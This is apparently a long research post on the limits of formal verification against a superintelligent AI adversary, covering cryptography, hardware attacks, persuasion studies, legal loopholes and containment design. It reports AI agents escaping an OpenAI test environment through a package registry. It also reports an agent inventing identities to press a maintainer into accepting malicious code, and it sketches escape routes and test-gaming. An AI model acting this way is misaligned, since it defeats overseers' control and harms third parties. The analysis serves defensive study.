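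Older assumptions seem safer too, since more people have tried to break them. Mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, by Bellovin's count. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which are newer and more efficient. If Valsorda is right, those who ignored the advice now have the stronger system. Lattice methods are newer still. Yilei Chen caused alarm in 2024 by announcing a fast quantum attack on a central lattice problem, but he soon found a bug that he couldn't fix, as Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* records.

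But a method's age counts for less when a few months of AI research can outdo decades of human work. How hard the best AI systems have tried to break the method now matters more. Valsorda finds the lattice papers reassuring because they suggest that the AI companies attacked the new standards and found nothing better. That is reasonable, although a superintelligent adversary would search harder than any model has so far.

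A combined scheme protects against one of its mathematical assumptions turning out to be wrong. In the most common one, two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then derive the message key from both, so an attacker has to break both methods. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, typically combined with an older method. Like the seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's dialogue, the two methods wouldn't fail independently, since an AI that is good enough at mathematics to break one is more likely to break the other. Still, the methods rely on very different problems, one involving elliptic curves and the other lattices, and combining them adds little overhead.

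Systems also need algorithms that people can replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness, and Hurst wants organisations to be able to change algorithms without an outage. It's good advice, but it makes security depend again on out-thinking the adversary, because defenders can replace a broken method only if they know it is broken. In 2026 they learned this from the companies that found the break, whereas a hostile superintelligence would keep it secret. Replacement also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded to decrypt later, which worries the NSA because it has secrets to keep for 75 years or more.

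People can avoid the contest for a few short, critical messages. Suppose a computer that runs a dangerous AI has no network connection, and a separate device will connect it only after receiving the next code on a list of 1,000 random 128-bit codes. The list takes up 16 kilobytes. Each guess has one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right, and no discovery in mathematics can improve those odds. An adversary would have to get hold of the list, bypass the device, or persuade the person with the list to send a code.

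## What a proof leaves out

Critics of formal verification object that every proof of safety is about a description of a system, and the real system may do things that the description omits. For example, no mathematical discovery would help an adversary guess a random 128-bit code, but the adversary might still find a way round the device that checks it. Whether a system does what people want depends on its specification, program, compiler, operating system and chip, and a gap in any one of them may be enough to make it unsafe.

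### Four conditions for relying on a checked proof

Suppose a proof checker accepts a proof that a program is safe. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must also hold before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe:

- the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs;
- the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction;
- the definitions in the theorem express what people mean by "safe";
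- the model matches the deployed system.

The bugs that people and AI found in Lean's kernel in 2026 made it unsound. One release fixed three that OpenAI had reported after AI testing, and an OpenAI agent had used one of the three to prove a false statement in two different ways. Running the same proof through several independent checkers makes it much less likely that such a bug will lead to a false statement being accepted.

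The consistency of the axioms is the least worrying condition. A safety theorem means that no run of the program ever breaks the specification. If the theorem were false, some run would break the specification after a finite number of steps. The axioms are strong enough to prove what happens in any finite run, so they would also prove that the program is unsafe, which would make them inconsistent. A safety theorem from consistent axioms is therefore true of the model. The axioms can't prove their own consistency, but every proof that uses them shares this assumption, and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

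For every deployment, people have to check again that the proof's model matches the system, and the adversary will be checking too. Kang and Kim's example is the July 2026 escape of agents from an OpenAI test environment. The environment had a package registry, a server from which the agents could fetch software. OpenAI tested it only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that made the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

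### From what people want to what the theorem requires

A theorem can also be true and irrelevant. In an example from Saxe, a program downloads data from trusted websites and executes it. Somebody has proved that for every piece of data *d*,

*d* is safe → executing *d* cannot read secrets, change protected files or gain extra privileges

An attacker takes over one of the trusted websites and replaces its data. The new data isn't safe, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the attacker reads the secrets even though the proof is still valid. The mistake is the unproved assumption that data from a trusted website is safe.

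The programmer could require a digital signature on every download, which would stop an attacker who controls the website but not the publisher's signing key. A better remedy is to write a routine that tests whether *d* is safe, prove the routine correct, and reject any data that fails. But if *d* can be an arbitrary program, the routine must also reject some safe programs, so the programmer would probably have to restrict downloads to a simpler format.

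Specifications can also contain ordinary mistakes. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries. Four were in the specifications and proofs. One specification of the key-exchange method ML-KEM had a wrong constant. For ML-DSA signatures, a wrong description of multiplication undermined other proofs that took it as an axiom.

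Commercial pressure may make this worse. When a proof fails just before a release, the company can fix the program or weaken the specification until the proof goes through. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that a weakened specification is hard to spot because the change looks like engineering judgement, and recommends reviewing every change to a specification as carefully as a change to the code. Review won't always help if the designers have trusted the wrong component, since a proof will then confirm that the program follows their mistaken design. Still, writing a specification forces them to state which components they trust, and to do so earlier than they otherwise would.

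### Program, compiler and operating system

Even a perfect specification protects only code proved to meet it. Kobeissi's other nine vulnerabilities were in unverified code next to the verified parts. In one of them, two versions of the same code ordered bytes differently, which caused decryption failures in Signal.

The test of a verified compression program on kirancodes.me had a similar result. In 105 million runs, an AI agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. Apart from the error in Lean's runtime, it found only that a malformed file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The verified code did extremely well. The archive reader could be verified too, but the program would still depend on the unverified runtime and on whatever the runtime depends on.

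Compilers can also introduce errors into a correct program. The large projects of 2026 avoided having to trust the compiler by proving theorems about the compiled file, but they had to trust a description of the processor instead.

The operating system can normally read and alter the memory of every program it runs, so a flaw in it can invalidate a proof about any of them. Even a kernel as small as seL4 had many defects before its developers proved it correct. People could run critical programs on seL4, but most software is written for Linux or Windows, which are thousands of times larger. Another option is a chip that protects a program's memory from the operating system. The proof then relies much less on the operating system, but more on the chip.

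### The processor

A proof about compiled code assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual requires. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs use the RISC-V instruction set. *VSpector* (2026) checked two RISC-V processors against 5,685 rules from their specifications and found 73 bugs, 42 of them new. In six of the new ones, the processor accepted an instruction that it should have rejected as illegal. Many such bugs would never affect a particular verified program, but an attacker who can run its own code on the same chip can search for one that does.

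A processor can also produce the right answers yet leak secrets through the time it takes. Suppose it multiplies two numbers in one clock cycle if either is zero and in four cycles otherwise. If a program multiplies by part of a secret key, its running time can then reveal whether that part is zero. Some cryptographic code assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some chips.

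An ordinary proof of correctness does not detect this kind of leak. For example, the manual may allow a processor to respond to an interrupt (a signal that needs its attention) either at once or one instruction later. A processor that responds at once only when a secret bit is 1 conforms to the manual but still reveals the bit.

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, prove a stronger property. Their *leakage contract* lists the events that may affect timing, such as which memory addresses the program uses and which way it branches. Let L(*s*) be the record of these events when the secret is *s*, and let T(*s*) be what an observer sees on each clock cycle. Leaving out interrupts and other outside inputs, the property is:

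if L(*s*₁) = L(*s*₂) for all secrets, then T(*s*₁) = T(*s*₂) for all secrets

So if a program's secrets don't affect any of the listed events, its timing reveals nothing about those secrets. In the multiplication example, "one of the numbers is zero" would be on the list, and the programmer would have to avoid multiplying by a secret. The proof covers every timing leak visible from one clock cycle to the next, including undiscovered ones, so a superintelligent adversary would gain nothing by looking for a new one.

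Lau and colleagues proved this for a simple processor that predicts which way a program will branch, a feature that some well-known timing attacks exploit. They then combined the proof with one about a program that uses the Salsa20 cipher. But the processor runs one thread, has a minimal set of instructions and can't change its program while running. The theorem also doesn't cover power consumption, timing differences within a clock cycle or attackers with physical access to the machine.

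### The physical chip

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep data private and computations correct even if an attacker controls all the other software on the machine. Companies use these environments to train private AI models and protect encrypted chats, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. The chip also signs reports, called *attestations*, that let a remote user check what it is running.

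In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues defeated these protections on current Intel and AMD server chips. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and observed the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted the keys used to sign Intel's attestations from machines that counted as fully up to date. With those keys, they could forge reports for unprotected computers and pass Nvidia's check while running AI software outside any protected area.

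The manufacturers had never promised to stop this. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside its threat model. That is consistent, but many customers use these chips because they don't trust the people who run the machines, and those people can open the case. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a chip is in a secure data centre. This helps, though users then have to trust the data centre's staff.

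Physical attacks are a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware, because some of its owners would want to defeat it. The threat model would need to include them. A proof could show that the device erases its keys whenever a sensor reports tampering, but only experiments can show whether the sensors detect every kind of tampering.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan chips using software alone, without physical access. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) applies proof to AMD's protected virtual machines, but its threat model excludes the extension that protects traffic with other devices. *Mjolnir* (2026) counts 34 known security bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, an open-source design whose firmware checks a machine's other software at startup. Its AI agents rediscovered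 18 of them with one model and 19 with another. Many of the bugs that both models missed could be recognised only by consulting an outside specification or knowing what the hardware must preserve when it restarts.

Programs also depend on memory to keep their data intact. In an attack called *Rowhammer*, software reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which can let one program alter another's data. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes how researchers got past the improved protections in DDR5 memory and took over an ordinary desktop computer. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that Rowhammer also flipped bits in most of 25 graphics processors with an older type of memory, though newer types withstood the attack.

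Under a new standard, memory will count how often the computer uses each row and raise an alert when the count gets too high. Google expects this to be reliable, but DDR5 systems already in use don't have it. Choosing the limit also requires knowing how memory fails. Keeping a row open for a long time can flip bits after far fewer accesses than Rowhammer needs, so a limit based on Rowhammer alone would be too high. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) documents another effect, which spreads along the columns of real memory chips.

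### Dickson's case against guarantees about the world

A proof about harm outside the computer also needs a world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody will soon have one good enough for the most important dangers. Mathematical proofs are about symbols and rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a computer could use to predict how a dangerous AI's actions would affect people.

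Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software. About half of all Mars missions had failed, but by one analysis software accounted for only about 20% of the risk. Eliminating all the software risk would still leave the other 80%, which includes broken parts and the landing itself.

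Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects a person might require simulating some 36 trillion cells over years.

Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At the same rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would describe a brain that was no longer alive. Somebody would also have to show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

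Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and measurements. That prediction has held up well so far, since by late 2026 the bottleneck was specifications and models rather than proofs.

### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro answered that people already know the laws behind everyday events. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, fits experiments at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. To exploit unknown physics, an adversary would probably need conditions that are very hard to create, and people could design systems to detect the attempt.

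He also pointed out that engineers don't simulate every atom in a bridge. They use tested equations, material properties and design rules, and they know roughly where these apply. An AI could supply a design with a proof that the design follows all the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or the engineer.

Nor does a guarantee always need a prediction. Omohundro's example is a weight on an ideal spring, which obeys

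*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*

where *m* is the weight's mass, *x* its distance from rest and *k* the spring's stiffness. If *v* is its speed, the total energy E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes. Since ½*mv*² can't be negative, ½*kx*² can't exceed E, and so

|*x*| ≤ √(2E/*k*)

If the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and the system has one joule of energy, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its rest position. Proving this doesn't require knowing where the weight started or calculating its path. The proof works like a program invariant and covers all future time.

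But anyone who pushes the weight adds energy, and the bound then fails. Engineers can include a maximum push in the model if they know what the adversary can do. One commenter similarly objected that design rules are meant for people who want the bridge to stay up, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that follows every rule and fails anyway. Omohundro accepted that current engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He sees proving that people have followed those rules as a first step, and expects stronger rules to come later.

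### Whether known physics gives usable models

The discussion then turned to whether known physics helps at all. One commenter argued that nobody has derived a detailed account of freezing water from fundamental theory without repeatedly consulting experiments. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and build in large margins because they can't calculate everything they leave out.

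Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, thought this understated the connection. Physicists know which effects they omit at each step, and usually know why those effects are small. Gravity between water molecules, for example, is far too weak to change the freezing point. The commenter expected the known laws to give the right answer if computing power were unlimited, but probably agreed that the need for approximations makes formal verification of the physical world very hard.

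Rowhammer is a good test, partly because Omohundro chose it himself. He proposed a formal model of the electrical effect that AI could use to rewrite programs so that they never cause a harmful pattern of memory accesses. Although known physics covers everything in a memory chip, *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) found that existing physical models failed to explain what real chips do. When software alternates between the rows on either side of a target, the best model predicted that ones would turn into zeros and that the reverse would be suppressed, but real chips showed both changes. New simulations reproduced the results once the researchers added details such as the uneven distribution of defects that trap charge.

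So usable models are possible, but they come from comparing calculations with measurements. The measurements here covered only a sample of chips, and an adversary needs just one chip that behaves differently. Omohundro seems right about the laws, and Dickson seems right about what it takes to get a guarantee from them.

### Synthesized DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro included machines that make DNA among the devices to secure by proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that each piece of DNA is safe for humans, and says that would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the human body's genetic material does, and an exact prediction would involve quantum chemistry.

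Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. A regulator or a safety committee would sign the sequences it had approved, and the machine would refuse to make anything without a valid signature. The theorem would be about the machine's software and hardware and would contain no biology.

Proving that a machine makes only DNA approved by a committee is a good goal, and far more achievable than proving that it makes only harmless DNA. But it is a weaker guarantee. The committee still has to judge what is harmless, and an adversary could try to mislead it, steal its signing key or use a machine without the restriction. The committee doesn't need a model of the whole human body to refuse a sequence it doesn't understand, though such refusals would delay some harmless research.

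### Harm to other people's systems

A commenter who strongly supports proof-carrying code raised what may be the hardest problem. People can prove that a program does what its owner wants, even under attack, but it is much harder to prove that the program harms nothing elsewhere. Suppose an old database server somewhere on the internet has an unknown bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. To rule out this harm, a proof about the program that sends the requests would need a description of that server and of every other system the program might reach.

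A program that can't contact anything would avoid the problem, but most useful programs need to contact something, so the owner of the database has to prevent the harm by proving that no request can corrupt the database. Omohundro applies the same logic in proposing to protect infrastructure such as software, chips and communications against a stated class of adversaries. He doesn't claim that every safety property people might want has a practical proof.

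Systems whose owners haven't done this work remain unprotected. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could avoid protected infrastructure and build its own somewhere hidden. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term designs require every AI to run on proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that happens the most dangerous.

### Which gaps shrink

Verification works best on gaps between two things people have written down, such as source code and compiled code, or a processor's manual and its circuit design. Joining the proofs can also remove a description from the trusted base. In Lau and colleagues' combined theorem, the processor proof establishes the leakage contract and the program proof assumes it. If the contract were wrong in a way that mattered, one of the two proofs would fail, so nobody has to trust it. As AI makes proofs easier to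 produce, people should be able to close many more gaps like this.

A proof doesn't cover either end of the chain from what people want to the machine they build. At one end, people have to decide what they want and judge whether the theorem expresses it. They can get better at this by reviewing specifications or by putting known bugs back to see whether the proof fails, as Google DeepMind did with Signal, but no proof can confirm that they got it right. At the other end, a circuit design becomes a physical chip in a particular building, and people have to measure, inspect and guard it. Better models of chips would narrow the gap between model and reality, but I see no comparable way to narrow it for a model of the whole world, which has to include people who may be open to persuasion.

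### What an incomplete proof is good for

A safety theorem with assumptions A₁ to Aₖ has the form

A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₖ → the harm doesn't happen

which is equivalent to

the harm happens → at least one of A₁ to Aₖ is false

An adversary who wants to cause that harm therefore has to make one of the assumptions fail.

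## Ways round a system that has been secured

An adversary that can't break any assumption behind a safety theorem can still cause harm through something the theorem doesn't cover. Saxe gives the example of a computer worm that needs no software flaws. It persuades people to hand over their passwords and credit card details, uses these details to pay for more computing power, copies itself and starts again. Proving every program on the internet correct wouldn't stop it, since a correct program lets in anyone with a valid password.

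The adversary could persuade the people who control a secured system, use the laws and institutions around it, or leave it alone and work through unsecured systems.

### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinion than a chat about a neutral topic did.

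| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

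The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were very bad at noticing false ones.

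In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over five to ten months.

Covert persuasion was much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot during those eight weeks and then had one openly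 persuasive conversation about the policy.

Covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, covert persuasion had a small effect, about a tenth that of the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of the users in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But even users who saw the arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. A passing mention is a weak argument, and some users noticed the attempt to persuade them. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

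### An official who guards a system

Neither experiment tested anyone whose job was to refuse. The participants had agreed to talk, and they lost little or nothing by changing their minds. An official guarding a dangerous system can anticipate hostile requests, follow written rules, end the conversation or ask a colleague. Persuading someone that a policy is good is also very different from persuading them to break a rule.

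In other ways the experiments probably understate the danger. An average shift in opinion matters in an election, but an attacker may need only one official to give way once, and can choose whom to approach. The attacker can also impersonate a colleague, offer a bribe or make a threat, which the researchers couldn't. The effect fades, but that matters less here because an approval takes only a moment. An official who uses an AI assistant to review requests would discuss the relevant subject with it all day, which would give it far more openings for covert persuasion. The AI systems tested were also far from superintelligent, so the results can't put an upper limit on what a superintelligent adversary could do.

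Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a UK AI Security Institute report on a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused, but the project's safety shouldn't have to depend on one person doing so every time.

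### Approvals that don't depend on one person

Designers can assume that the adversary will sometimes persuade somebody, and limit what it gains, for example by giving each person and program narrow permissions. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann recommend *capability-based security*, an idea from the 1960s. A program can act on a file or device only if it holds an unforgeable token for that file or device. If an organisation treats its staff the same way, an official who gives in can hand over only the little they control.

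Another way is to require several approvals. Suppose an adversary can get each official to approve a harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others.

| Rule | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 20% | 60% |
| Three officials must all agree | 0.8% | 22% |
| Any three of five must agree | 5.8% | 68% |
| Three must agree, but the same argument convinces all or none | 20% | 60% |

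Requiring three approvals helps a great deal against the weaker persuader. Against the stronger one, the three-of-five rule is worse than a single official, because the adversary can fail to persuade two people and still succeed. Organisations like such rules because work can continue when somebody is ill, but they have to weigh that convenience against the risk. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. With *p* = 0.2 and three officials who must all agree, an adversary that can make a hundred independent requests succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

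Officials who read the same forged report aren't independent. It would help to give them separate sources of information and to choose at least one who has no contact with the AI. Secret sharing can then mathematically enforce the rule that several officials must agree, because an official whom the AI has persuaded can't use their share of the key alone.

The persuasion experiments are also a reason to limit what the AI can send to the officials. A small verified program could enforce a limit of 50 words and one message a day. That would remove the speed advantage Hackenburg and colleagues found, though a superintelligent adversary might be very persuasive in 50 words. A form with a few fixed choices would leave even less room for persuasion.

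A delay between approval and action gives other people time to object, but designers shouldn't count on the persuasion wearing off if the adversary talked someone into approving. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had their chatbot present a favourable view of social media to people they had paid to discuss it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. The delay is useful only if the adversary can't hide the pending action or block its cancellation. It can also do harm when the action is an urgent repair.

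The most secure option is to make some actions impossible for anyone to authorise. For example, a computer that runs a dangerous AI might send its records to a monitoring machine through an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The hardware can't carry a message back, so nobody can approve one. An adversary could still persuade somebody to install a second cable, so the designer also has to control who can enter the room. The people in charge also can't send something back quickly if they later have a good reason to.

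### Laws and institutions

Institutions also run on rules, and these rules have flaws. In *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world*, Schneier treats the tax code as a kind of program, with loopholes as its vulnerabilities and tax avoidance strategies as its exploits. He cites a definition of a hack as something "that a system permits, but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers".

Suppose a law taxes every gift above 10,000. A parent who wants to give 100,000 can avoid the tax by making ten gifts of 10,000. The legislature might be happy with that, or it might have wanted to tax large transfers and forgotten that people could split them. The intention isn't clear from the text of the law. A proof that the tax office's software applies the law exactly as written would only guarantee that the loophole works every time.

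The specification errors that weaken software proofs have the same cause, but the owner of a program can often explain what they meant. Hundreds of legislators may vote for a law for different reasons, so there may be no single intention to formalise. Schneier argues that people always leave their goals underspecified. For example, someone who asks for a coffee doesn't add that you mustn't snatch it from a stranger.

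Schneier worries about people who instruct an AI to look for loopholes, but he worries more about an AI that uses one by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal, because people might not notice. He recalls that Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and that the cheat went undetected for years. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick, and its programmers might be satisfied with the result.

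A flaw in the law can also disable a government. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes how Australia discovered in 2017 that some members of parliament held a second citizenship, which the constitution had prohibited since 1901. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. An AI that found several such flaws could save them for when a government tried to restrain it.

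In mid-2025, AI models weren't good at finding flaws in laws. Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant serious flaws in existing laws, and the best of six models found 10% of them. By October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts had used language models to find what they believe are previously unrecorded flaws in German law (*Legal exploits may emerge at scale*). The German constitution requires each government regulation to cite the statute that authorises it, and provisions that go beyond the cited authority are void. In one of their examples, a new rule that makes certain documents about occupational diseases confidential may be void because the government failed to cite the authority it needed.

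This is a modest flaw, and they chose to publish only flaws they thought wouldn't cause serious harm. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, says such work is at an early stage but is "definitely something that's coming".

Courts give the law a defence that software lacks, because a judge can decide that a clever reading isn't what the law means. Ringe and Folkerts say that courts deal with most exploits this way. But some flaws do their damage before anyone can get a ruling. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports Schneier's warning that legislatures are far too slow to fix loopholes the way software companies fix code.

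Lawmakers could try to out-think an adversary by using AI to search their drafts for loopholes. They can also make the law less fragile. For example, some legal systems treat an official's decisions as valid even if someone later finds a mistake in the appointment. This rule limits the damage without anyone having to find the mistake first. An adversary would still have plenty of other weaknesses to exploit, because nobody can prove that a whole body of law does what people want.

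### Somewhere else to go

A commenter on Dickson's essay warned that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure underground or away from Earth, where self-replicating machines would make whatever it needed. The AI would need fairly good robots to start, but the commenter thought robotics was advancing quickly.

Omohundro's long-term answer is to run every AI on a single proven infrastructure. To find hidden AIs in the dangerous period before then, he suggested networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation. Countries might accept such sensors because the proof would protect their other secrets. But he admitted he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

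If every AI shared a single infrastructure, an error in its rules or hardware would affect all of them at once, and whoever could change the rules would have enormous power. This would make the infrastructure an ideal target for an adversary good at persuasion.

Peterson and colleagues want to avoid central solutions because they expect that even if the first artificial general intelligence stays locked in a perfect box, knowledge of how to build others will spread quickly, and some people will release theirs. The only limits on these AIs will then be the rules that other systems enforce, and that enforcement will fail if the underlying computers are insecure. They conclude that trustworthy computing has to come before the other protections. Each system protects itself, so the defence doesn't depend on keeping every AI in one place.

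Peterson and colleagues think the main obstacle is adoption. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but people have built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on insecure foundations and won't start again. They therefore propose growing secure systems inside the existing ones until they can replace them, much as personal computers developed alongside mainframes. They compare this to building codes that require owners to strengthen a building against earthquakes when they renovate it.

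That seems more realistic than replacing everything at once, but the transition would be long. Open-source software already has a backlog of unrepaired flaws, so a quick replacement of the foundations seems unlikely. Peterson and colleagues also predict that a major attack would make people spend more on familiar methods, even ineffective ones, because an emergency feels like a bad time to experiment.

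The decentralised plan also has the problem of hidden places. To defend against advanced nanotechnology, Peterson and colleagues propose a network of automated watchers that also watch one another, built to an open design and released by many parties at once. Like Omohundro's sensors, the watchers would reveal information to people only when something met criteria agreed in advance. But the network would need an effective monopoly of force and very wide coverage. The two proposals differ mainly in who would control the defences. Both would leave an adversary somewhere to hide until they covered nearly everything, and the paper itself points out that the illegal drug trade operates on a huge scale despite decades of policing.

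### What to secure first

Whether partial coverage reduces the total risk depends on whether the adversary can get the same result elsewhere. Suppose an AI wants to copy itself to any one of ten data centres, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success:

| Data centres secured | Chance that the AI copies itself to at least one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 0% |

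If an adversary needs to get into only one of ten systems, securing five of them achieves almost nothing, and securing the last one achieves as much as securing the other nine. An adversary that can keep trying new methods would probably get into the remaining one eventually, so securing nine might only delay it. This supports Omohundro's view that his plan needs every AI to run on proven infrastructure, and it explains why the transition to that infrastructure is so dangerous.

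The calculation is very different for a target with no substitute. Suppose an attack on a laboratory has a 50% chance of success and would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 500. The owner then secures the laboratory, and the adversary turns to a payment company, where it has an 80% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected harm falls to 80, even though the attack is more likely to succeed. It could instead rise if the adversary turned to something more dangerous than the laboratory, or if the owner trusted the proof so much that they stopped watching for other attacks.

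This favours starting with things that could do irreversible harm and that an adversary couldn't easily replace. Nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms fit that description well, and Tegmark and Omohundro also put them first. Peterson and colleagues think the most urgent task is upgrading the software of the American electricity grid. They cite an estimate from the insurer Lloyd's that an attack could do up to $1 trillion of damage, and warn that repairs could take months or years. Saxe recommends spending where each dollar prevents the most expected harm.

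The computers that developers use to train and test their most capable models also belong near the top of the list. Until an AI has copied itself elsewhere, it has only one place to escape from, so securing it protects everything else. After an escape, defenders face the problem of the ten data centres, but have far more than ten to secure.

Controlling the supply of chips may offer another chance to stop a hidden AI. It would still need processors, and until it could make its own it would have to buy or steal them. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones. If those factories made only the provably compliant chips that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, an adversary would have to use older chips or build a factory, which would delay it and might attract attention. But millions of powerful chips without such restrictions already exist, and nobody can make them provably compliant after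 they have been sold.

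## Designing AI that does not become an adversary

People who secure chips, laboratories and power grids are preparing for an adversary that already exists. If that adversary is an AI run by its own makers, they could have stopped it earlier, when they wrote the training code and started the program. If the AI is now looking for a way past them, both kinds of defence have started too late.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a design rule, which is that an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict. Developers who give an AI an off-switch should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only afterwards how to guard it. ("Wants" is shorthand here. An AI wants an outcome if it selects actions that tend to bring that outcome about.)

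The argument treats an AI as a search for plans that achieve its goal, such as putting a strawberry on a plate. If an AI wants internet access and its makers keep it on an isolated computer, it searches for ways out, and they hope it finds none. It might send mobile-phone signals by controlling the pattern of its memory accesses, or talk an operator into connecting it. Arbital points out that people have already thought of both, so the main worry is the routes nobody has thought of. By this rule, the design has failed as soon as the search begins, because even an unsuccessful search uses the makers' computing power to look for ways to defeat them.

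Barriers are still useful as fallbacks. A nuclear power plant has a concrete containment shell in case the core melts down, but the shell doesn't make a meltdown acceptable. Developers should likewise keep an unfinished AI off the internet. If it ever tries to escape, they should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was false.

By this standard, OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 went wrong before anything escaped, since the company had set its models to search for exploits and relied on the test environment to contain them. The standard is demanding, because developers run such tests to learn what a model could do in the wrong hands, and it's hard to see how they could measure hacking skill without letting the model search for exploits.

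### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* uses internet access to explain three approaches developers can take to an AI. If they have *directed* it successfully, they can give it full access and it will use the internet for good, because it wants to and understands which actions are good. If they have *limited* it, an unexpected connection makes no difference, because it thinks only about what they have approved, and they haven't approved the internet. If they *oppose* it, they assume it would misuse a connection and try to prevent one, for example by putting its processors in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

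Sandboxes, one-way cables and the layer that Moon and Varshney verified are all ways of opposing the AI. Under Arbital's approach, an AI's makers would add such measures only to a design they already expect to be safe without them.

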